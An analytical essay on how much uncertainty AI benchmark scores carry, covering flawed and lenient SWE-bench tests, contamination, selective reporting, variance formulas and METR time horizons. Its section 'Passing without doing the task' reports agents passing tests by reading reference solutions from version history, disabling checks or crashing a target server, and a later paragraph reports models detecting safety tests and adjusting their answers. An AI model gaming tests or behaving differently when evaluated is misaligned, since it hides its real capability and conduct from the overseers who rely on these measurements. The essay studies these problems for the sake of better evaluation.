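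The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required one particular implementation, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them could score no higher than about 84%.

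Models that had memorized the answers exceeded that ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the parameter might have been introduced in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe other models about the tasks over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce original fixes or exact details of some tasks. OpenAI gives examples rather than rates, so its evidence shows the direction of this error but not its size.

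The tests could also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. Of 11,041 fixes by the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests, 19.8% failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. A language model wrote the new tests, and some may reject valid fixes, although the researchers tried to remove requirements specific to one solution. METR's maintainers rejected a larger share, about half of the passing changes they saw.

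| Fault in SWE-bench Verified | Effect on scores | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict, or tasks unclear | Lowers them | Up to 16 points |
| Tests too lenient | Raises them | 15 points on average for the top 30 agents |
| Tasks or fixes in the training data | Raises them | Unknown, but up to 6 points for GPT-5.2 from the near-impossible tasks alone |

The first two errors happen to be about the same size, but they affect different tasks. A score of 80% could be close to the share of tasks a model can really do even if many bad fixes passed and many good ones failed.

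In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro, in July according to Ganhotra. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The engineers who reviewed the tasks put the figure at 34%, and lenient tests were the main problem in only 9% of the benchmark. If the remaining broken tasks, 25% of the benchmark, had been impossible, no model could have scored above 75%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Some of these tasks were presumably difficult rather than impossible to pass, but models may also have known the solutions or found them during the test.

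### Passing without doing the task

Some models found the solutions during the test. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to search 3,810 successful runs on five agent benchmarks for passes that agents had achieved by exploiting the test. The most common method was to look up the reference solution in the code's version history, which the benchmark's builders had left accessible.

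On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks that involved an exploit rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6-Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The runs did not all use the same settings, so the differences may not be due to the models alone.

A model may exploit a test it could have passed honestly, so these percentages don't measure how much scores are inflated. GPT-5.6-Sol passed 104 of the compared tasks, 71 of them with an exploit. GPT-6 Astra used no exploits and still passed 96. The drop was larger between Fable 5, which passed 49 tasks, and Fable 5.1, which passed 36. These comparisons are rough because the newer models may also be better at programming, but many of the exploited tasks were evidently passable without an exploit.

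Exploits can also be rare. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past evaluations by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of runs had succeeded by finding newer versions of the code and at least 0.2% by disabling checks. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, at least 4.8% had succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

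### Publishing the best of several results

Even if a test has no faults, a developer can inflate a score by running the test several times and publishing only the best result. If the results differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of σ, the best one is too high on average by about 0.6σ for two results, 1.5σ for ten and 2σ for 27. For the hypothetical model that scores 80%, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between runs, publishing the best of five runs would add about 1 point.

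Chatbot Arena converts its users' votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers could test many versions of a model there privately and make only one public. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To see how much ratings could vary by chance alone, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

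The margins of error on those ratings were about 20 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10. The best of 27 identical models would therefore score about 20 points too high. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the best one is real. If the true differences were as large as the chance ones, half of the gain would be real. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and 50 points for 20 in another, so the live test is the better guide. They acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

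### Weak setups and models that notice the test

Weak setups, by contrast, usually lower scores, so a low score from one is only a lower bound on what the model can do. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, it noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the software around the model. It therefore wanted risk assessments to allow for improvements that outsiders might add later.

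Budgets have the same effect. In *SaltBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 solved 13 of 15 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the two failures were the only tasks on which it reached the limit of 40 calls. Zhang, Da and colleagues also had to raise the default answer limit from 256 tokens to 1,000 because the lower limit cut off some models' working on grade-school arithmetic.

In safety tests, a model may behave differently because it recognizes the test. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo Research, an evaluation lab in Singapore, put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 recognized the test and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 did so 39%. Such models may look safer than they are, which is the most worrying possibility. But a model that treats a scenario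 as fiction might also play a harmful role that it would refuse if it thought the scenario was real. The direction of this error is therefore less certain than that of contamination, and we can't tell its size from recognition rates.

### Tests on withheld data

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious protection against contamination. NIST (2026) is doing this in its AI Technology Evaluation program, launched in July. Outside organizations supply unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. It plans to publish scores with measures of uncertainty. The program began with three tests, which cover quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, and with results from a single model. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks.

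Keeping test questions secret removes one cause of inflated scores but does little about the others, as *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out. It adds that even an uncontaminated score is hard to interpret if nobody reports the software and budget behind it. Secrecy can also hide wrong answer keys. Ansari and colleagues could not get the official solutions to one of their six benchmarks, so they derived their own. Zhang, Da and colleagues partly addressed this problem by promising to release their private arithmetic problems by June 2025, so that others could eventually check them.

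NIST's program also doesn't yet support claims about general ability. NIST warns readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, but thinks some generalization may become possible with many more tests.

### Do the errors cancel between models?

Errors that shift every model's score by the same amount cancel out in a comparison, and some of the errors above come fairly close to that. With the stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, four of the leading agents lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points, so they shared about 12 points of the error. But only 2 points had separated these agents on the original leaderboard, so differences of up to 4.6 points in their losses were enough to move the first-placed agent to fifth.

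Errors in an answer key can make a stronger model's lead look smaller than it is. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between GPT-5.6-Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6 points to 14 after the corrections. On CMT-Benchmark, it stayed at about 10 points. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if an object appears in an image, which changed the models' ranking significantly.

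Contamination affects models much less evenly. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average of the four base models before the adjustment for contamination and the lowest after it. Even if the adjustment is too harsh, a leak of 80% of GSM8K in one model and 1% in another is unlikely to cancel out when the two are compared.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that contaminated benchmarks may inflate the scores of OpenAI's rivals, especially open models, which would give the company a strategic reason to abandon them. The worst measured leaks are in open models. But outsiders can run the most revealing tests only on models whose base versions are public, so closed models may have unmeasured leaks. OpenAI's audit also found contamination in its own model.

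Selective reporting more clearly favored large companies. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs in the period they studied. They also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

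How carefully developers run the tests also matters. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer found that all four of its agent benchmarks were open to exploits, and removed the leaked version history before testing its own models. This makes its scores more trustworthy, but they may look worse than those of a developer who used the official versions.

The interval for the difference between two scores may therefore need a different shape from the interval for a single score. Suppose contamination has raised each of two models' scores by an unknown amount between 0 and 5 points. Each score can only be too high, so its interval needs to extend further on the lower side. The difference between the scores could be wrong by up to 5 points in either direction, so its interval needs to extend further on both sides unless the evaluator knows which model gained more.

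## How much wider the interval should be, and what to report

If errors can either raise or lower a score, the interval should be wider on both sides. How much wider depends mostly on how far a typical model's score on one benchmark is from its ability, and evaluators rarely know this distance.

### The variance of a capability estimate

Suppose a model takes K benchmarks of n items each, and an analyst has already subtracted each benchmark's overall difficulty. Each score is then the model's capability plus a benchmark-specific deviation, item-sampling error and run-to-run error. If these errors are independent, their variances add up, and averaging over the benchmarks divides the total by K:

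variance of the estimate = (σ_B² + σ_I²/n) / K

Here σ_B is the standard deviation of the benchmark-specific deviation, and σ_I² is the variance of a single result. With one right-or-wrong answer per item, σ_I² is p(1 − p), which includes variation from both the choice of items and randomness between runs. Adding items shrinks only the second term, while adding benchmarks shrinks both.

Now assume that σ_B is 5 points. For the invented model, with 80% on 500 problems, the second term is 80 × 20/500 = 3.2, and the 95% margin of error is

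1.96 × √(25 + 3.2) = 10.4 points

The interval widens from 76.5–83.5% to 69.6–90.4%. It is now a range for the model's average score across mathematics benchmarks as easy as this one. In the example, that average is 79%.

| Test | Ordinary margin | Margin with a 5-point deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark, 500 problems | ±3.5 | ±10.4 |
| One benchmark, 5,000 problems | ±1.1 | ±9.9 |
| Four benchmarks, 125 problems each | ±3.5 | ±6.0 |
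| Four benchmarks, 500 problems each | ±1.8 | ±5.2 |

Using ten times as many problems from one source narrows the interval by only half a point. Spreading the original 500 problems over four benchmarks narrows it far more and requires few extra model calls. If the 5-point figure is right, the ordinary interval from 500 problems contains the model's average over such benchmarks only about half the time, and the ordinary interval from 5,000 problems contains it about 17% of the time.

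The 5-point deviation is illustrative, and the estimates from ranking data and leaderboards ranged from about 2 points to at least 7. The margin for 500 problems would be 5.3 points with a deviation of 2 points and 14.2 with a deviation of 7. So the correct interval could be one and a half to four times as wide as the ordinary one. The calculation also assumes the benchmark's difficulty is known, which is optimistic for a new benchmark that few models have taken.

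### Deviations that go together

Four benchmarks are worth less than four if they favor the same models, as they may when they share a format or a style of problem. If the deviations have a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

σ_B² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K + σ_I²/(nK)

This is the correction Qiu used for problems from a shared template, applied here to benchmarks. If the benchmarks' deviations have a correlation of 0.3, the margin for four benchmarks of 500 problems rises from 5.2 to 7.0 points. The margin is still 6.1 points with ten benchmarks and 5.4 with an unlimited number, which is wider than for four benchmarks with unrelated deviations. An evaluator who can add another benchmark should therefore look for one that differs in format and source from those already in use.

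### The difference between two models

A comparison of two models involves two deviations. If they are unrelated, their variances add up. In the earlier comparison, the second model led by 4 points on the same 500 problems, with a standard error of 1.7. The margin for its lead in mathematical ability is

1.96 × √(25 + 25 + 1.7²) = 14.3 points

so the interval runs from about −10 to +18 instead of from 0.6 to 7.4. An average lead of 4 points would become statistically significant only after about 13 such benchmarks. Two versions of one developer's model are easier to compare because they have probably had much of the same training. If their deviations correlate at 0.7, the margin on a single benchmark falls to 8.3 points.

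An assumed deviation of 5 points looks reasonable when compared with published results. In May 2026, CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published results for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 beat it by 17 points on a test of abstract reasoning and lost to it by 5 on mock AIME problems. Across the nine benchmarks, Opus's lead had a standard deviation of 8.6 points. Dividing by √2 gives about 6 points per model, including item-sampling error. Some of that is real variation in ability, because the benchmarks cover five different fields.

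CAISI also used item response theory to combine 16 benchmarks into one capability value per model, and gave DeepSeek V4 a value of 800 with a 95% margin of 28. On this scale, a 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. The formula gives each model a single ability and has no term for how much better or worse the model does on a particular benchmark than that ability predicts. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6, which CAISI placed at 999. Switching from DeepSeek's benchmarks to CAISI's therefore lowered V4 by roughly 200 points, or seven times the stated margin, and raised its estimated lag behind the leading American models from about two months to eight. This probably overstates the effect of an impartial change of benchmarks, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and DeepSeek presumably picked favorable ones.

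The statistical methods may also be less reliable for AI benchmarks. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that the standard estimation methods come from human testing, which has more test-takers and far fewer items than AI evaluation. CAISI's analysis, for example, used only 35 models.

### Why the top score should come down

The model at the top of a leaderboard has usually been lucky as well as good, for the same reason that the best of several runs is too high. If scores err with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, the best of ten equally able models will score about 8 points too high on average. A better estimate pulls each score toward the average of comparable models:

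estimate = average + λ × (score − average), where λ = σ_C² / (σ_C² + error variance)

Here σ_C is the standard deviation of true ability within the group. Suppose a model tops a leaderboard with 80% and the average is 71%. If σ_C is 10 points, as it might be among open models of many sizes, λ is 100/128.2 = 0.78 and the estimate is 78%. If the leaderboard contains only frontier models and σ_C is 3 points, λ is 9/37.2 = 0.24 and the estimate is 73%. In that case, most of the model's 9-point lead over the average is probably error.

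Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. When every model has the same λ and the same average, shrinkage changes the gaps between models but not their order. A new flagship model shouldn't be pulled toward the average of a leaderboard full of small models, because there was good reason to expect it to do better before anyone tested it.

### What published error bars cover

Most current error bars cover much less than this, and many are hard to interpret. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* surveys how developers label their error bars. Google DeepMind reported a mathematics system's accuracy plus or minus one standard error. Scale AI puts a plus-or-minus figure after each score on its leaderboard and calls it only a "range". Anthropic described some error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they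 showed standard errors or confidence intervals. Sampling within problems presumably keeps the problems fixed, so the bars would cover only run-to-run error.

An error bar of one standard error contains the target about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does, and to take two bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference. Bars showing 95% intervals can mislead in the other direction. When two of them just touch, the difference typically has a p-value of about 0.006, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Arawjo thinks this extra caution is arguably justified for AI benchmarks because their construct validity is poor. The caution is reasonable, but a reader can't tell how much has been added or whether it is enough.

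Government evaluators mix conventions too. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the charts of overall capability have 95% intervals, the charts for individual benchmarks have standard errors, and the table of results gives plus-or-minus figures without a label. Readers can work out that these are standard errors, because the simple formula gives 2.0 points for the reported score of 75.3% on 489 SWE-bench Verified problems. GPT-5.5's perfect score on 30 mock AIME problems appears as 100.0 ± 0.0, although its 95% Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%.

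The same assessment shows how large the omitted errors can be. CAISI used a prompt supplied by the developer for its mathematics benchmarks and notes that scores were 5–10% lower without it, while the standard errors for GLM-5.2 on those benchmarks are between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

Averaging scores into a composite index reduces the benchmark-specific deviation but does not eliminate it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index built from nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. If each evaluation had a 5-point deviation and equal weight, the deviations would contribute a margin of 3.3 points to the average if uncorrelated, or 6.0 if they correlated at 0.3. Rerunning the nine evaluations would not reveal these deviations. Epoch AI publishes an interval for each model on its capability index. Those intervals can allow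 for the deviations, but not for an advantage that a model has on every benchmark.

Researchers in some fields rarely report uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed studies that tested AI systems for fairness in hiring and found that 21 of 28 reported results were single numbers with no measure of variability.

### METR's time horizons

METR publishes some of the widest intervals in AI evaluation, for its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures as a function of task length, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

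For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is more than four times the estimate, while the lower end is a bit more than a third of it. METR stresses that this interval should be taken seriously. It comes from bootstrapping the tasks, and a resample that happens to contain fewer hard tasks gives a much longer horizon.

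Such an interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In a March post on modeling assumptions, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in each direction. The horizon also depends on the type of curve, and the published interval doesn't account for that uncertainty. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 was already in the unreliable range.

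According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower a model's horizon more than the easy ones raise it. METR's method doesn't model this variation, and the paper concludes that the published horizons for 80% success are about ten times too long. The paper acknowledges that its own intervals are too narrow because it treats human completion times as exact.

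The choice of trend line matters as much for extrapolation. Four curves fit the historical horizons equally well. The same analysis estimated when the horizon will reach 125 years of human work, and the 95% interval is June 2031 to October 2033 with a straight-line trend and July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic one. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the other curve is right.

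METR's revision of its task set is a small test of the benchmark-specific deviation. When METR released an updated set in January, the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) thought that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore reflected a slightly different trend. Its intervals for doubling times describe the chance of getting the same estimate with an entirely new set of tasks. The old and new sets overlapped substantially, so their results should have agreed more closely than the intervals suggest.

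METR may still be able to rank models whose individual intervals are wide. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called the intervals "egregious" and objected that METR's chart cut off the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval. A reply, apparently from METR's staff, agreed that the intervals are large but said their width comes mostly from the task set that all the models share, so the differences between models are generally significant. As with any paired comparison, this holds for the tasks in METR's set and others like them. On a different kind of work, the models' deviations would again affect the comparison.

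### Two reports that separate their errors

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, show how a benchmark can report several kinds of uncertainty without confusing them. Practicing engineers wrote 100 programming tasks for codebases they knew, and seven models attempted each task five times in October 2026. The paper gives three kinds of interval and explains what each is for:

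| Interval | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task-sampling | A different but equally reasonable set of tasks | ±3.3 to ±5.5 points |
| Run-to-run | New attempts at the same 100 tasks | ±0.4 to ±1.9 points |
| Paired | One model's lead over another on new tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 over GPT-6 Astra: 3.6 points (−1.4 to 9.7) |

The public leaderboard shows the first kind of interval, which is the right choice for most readers because someone who saw only the run-to-run intervals (±1.9 for Opus 5.5 and ±1.5 for Astra) might take the 3.6-point gap as settled.

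Claude Fable 5.1's run-to-run margin of 0.4 points is probably too small. Its attempts at a single task varied more than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points, which implies a margin of about 1.5 points over 500 attempts. The published margin is based on only five benchmark totals, which seem to have been close together by chance. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for software engineering research, recommends reporting a model's stability separately from the precision of its average. This matters for Fable 5.1 because a user who makes one attempt at a task is affected by the 16.9-point variation, which the margin on the average doesn't show.

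Even the task-sampling intervals omit some sources of uncertainty. Seventeen engineers wrote the final 100 tasks, about six each, but the standard error treats the tasks as independent. If tasks by the same engineer tend to suit the same models, the intervals should be wider. The researchers also excluded and reran attempts that hit a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5. If those attempts had counted as zero, its score would have been roughly 3 points lower, a drop equal to most of its lead over Astra. Partial credit would probably have made the drop smaller, but no interval in the paper accounts for the effect of excluding these attempts.

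The interval also leaves out the benchmark-specific deviation, which a second benchmark suggests is large. Four of the seven models are within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, another set of newly written programming tasks, but are spread over 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash falls from third place to sixth. The two benchmarks use different scoring rules and software, so Vrdoljak and colleagues call the comparison indicative. They limit their claim for ExpertCrowd-SWE to whether an agent working alone and offline can turn a short request into a change that an expert's grader accepts, and they say the benchmark doesn't rank coding products or overall model quality.

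A second good example comes from a detective game. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, gave models and five computer science students the same 11 mystery cases, with 37 questions in all, and converted each model's average score into a percentile of human performance. GPT-5 came out at the 98th percentile. The researchers then resampled the human players, the questions and the model's five runs, first separately and then together:

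| What was resampled | GPT-5 (95% interval) | GPT-4.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 93–100 | 1–82 |
| Questions | 90–100 | 34–71 |
| Runs | 96–98 | 45–61 |
| All three | 86–100 | 0–91 |

In a cautious version of the headline, Leelawat and Griffin say they are 95% confident that GPT-5 is at the 86th percentile or higher. That sentence is easy to understand and reflects how little data there was. For GPT-4.1, the best estimate was the 53rd percentile, but the interval is so wide that the study provides almost no information about how it compares with people. Other researchers can also see from the breakdown that adding players would help a great deal and that adding runs would barely help.

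The combined interval leaves out variation from the prompt and the grader. GPT-5's score ranged from 2.02 to 2.18, on a scale from 0 to 3, when the researchers separately tested three prompting schemes. That spread is smaller than the standard error of 0.17 for a single run. GPT-4.1 graded all the answers, including its own, and agreed with human graders about as often as they agreed with one another. The larger problem is that five students from one university are a weak basis for a percentile of human reasoning.

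### NIST's advice

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide for people who run automated benchmarks. Its three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results (CAISI, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to Smith's summary of the draft (2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*), evaluators should name the construct and the intended use of the measurement, and say whether the benchmark measures the construct directly or is only a proxy. They should also report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

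The draft's statistical advice is close to the first of the four views. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, quotes the relevant passages. NIST adds together two sources of variation, the randomness of the model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test items. It warns that the analysis may not account for prompt format or task conditions, which can cause random or systematic variation. An evaluator who follows the draft would therefore include item-sampling error in the interval and describe prompts and construct validity in words.

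In July, an international network of ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, built on the draft in *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026). *Best Practice* advises evaluators to define the construct precisely in advance, because the definition limits the claims they can make from the results. It also says they should measure the construct's parts separately and state which aspects they have excluded. It does not cover how to interpret results, which is where the width of the interval becomes a problem.

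A careful evaluator could follow all this advice and still publish a score of 80% plus or minus 3.5 points labeled "mathematical reasoning". Qualifying the claim in the text won't help the many readers who see only the chart.

### Objections to the wider interval

The ordinary interval comes from data, but the extra width comes largely from an analyst's judgment that deviations are about 5 points. Another analyst could say 2 or 7. An evaluator could pick a large value to dismiss an unwelcome result, or a small one to make a weak result look solid. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* notes that there is no agreed standard for reporting this kind of uncertainty.

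But an interval for mathematical ability that leaves the deviation out amounts to assuming that it is zero, which is a judgment too, and a worse one than 5. The assumption can also be tested. If deviations have a standard deviation of 5 points, the invented model's score on another 500-problem mathematics benchmark, after adjusting for difficulty, should fall within

1.96 × √(2 × (25 + 3.2)) = 14.7 points

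of its first score 95% of the time. Anyone with scores for many models on pairs of mathematics benchmarks can check that, and replace the 5 if it fails. Until then, an evaluator can state the assumed value and show the interval for two or three others.

Whether an interval from 70% to 90% is too wide to be useful depends on the decision. A company that needs a model to solve at least 65% of such problems can go ahead, because the whole interval is above 65%. A company choosing between two models 4 points apart can't settle the choice with this benchmark, and it may do better to choose on price or to test both models on its own work. If the thresholds for nearly every decision fall inside the interval, the claim is probably too broad for the evidence.

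Dangerous capabilities need different treatment because underestimating them has different consequences from overestimating them. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model can do less than 15% of the tasks in a hazardous field, and the model solves 12% of 500 test tasks. The ordinary one-sided 95% upper limit is 14.4%, so the model passes. With a benchmark-specific deviation of 5 points, the upper limit is 20.6%, and the model fails. Five points may be too large a deviation at such a low score, since models have less room to differ near zero, but the model still fails with 3 points, which gives a limit of 17.5%. None of these limits allows for weak prompting or a tight budget, which would make the score understate what the model can do.

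NIST's draft recognizes that high-stakes assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behavior. The Princeton comment asks NIST to also recommend reporting how severe failures are, as well as how often they happen. Shrinkage, which pulls an unusually high score toward the average, makes sense for a buyer who wants an unbiased estimate, but a safety team that uses it is discounting the result it should follow up. The upper end of the interval is often the least certain part, as with METR's horizon for Opus 4.5, because benchmarks have too few tasks that are hard enough.

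### One interval or several

An evaluator could report the widest interval alone, or give one for each claim that readers might want to make. For the invented model, the second option would look like this:

| Claim | Margin around 80% | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 500 problems | ±1.8 | A quarter of the variance comes from run-to-run luck |
| Accuracy on new problems of the same kind | ±3.5 | The problems are independent draws |
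| The same, averaged over reasonable prompts | ±4.0 | Prompts vary by 1 point |
| Average score on other mathematics benchmarks this easy | ±10.4 | Benchmark-specific deviations vary by 5 points |

The first two rows follow NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The last row doesn't add the third row's prompt error separately, because estimates of the benchmark-specific deviation usually already include differences in procedure.

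A single wide interval is simpler, and nobody can pick a more flattering one from the same table. But it mixes errors the evaluator measured with errors the evaluator assumed, and readers can't remove the part that doesn't apply to them. Someone who only cares about new problems of the same kind would see a margin three times too wide. It also hides which error to work on. In the table, a second benchmark would reduce the error much more than better prompts, which would barely help.

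It seems better to report several labeled intervals, as long as the most prominent one matches the headline claim. A developer who announces a score on a named benchmark can put 80% plus or minus 3.5 points on the chart, but one who announces that a model is good at mathematics should show plus or minus 10.4 points.
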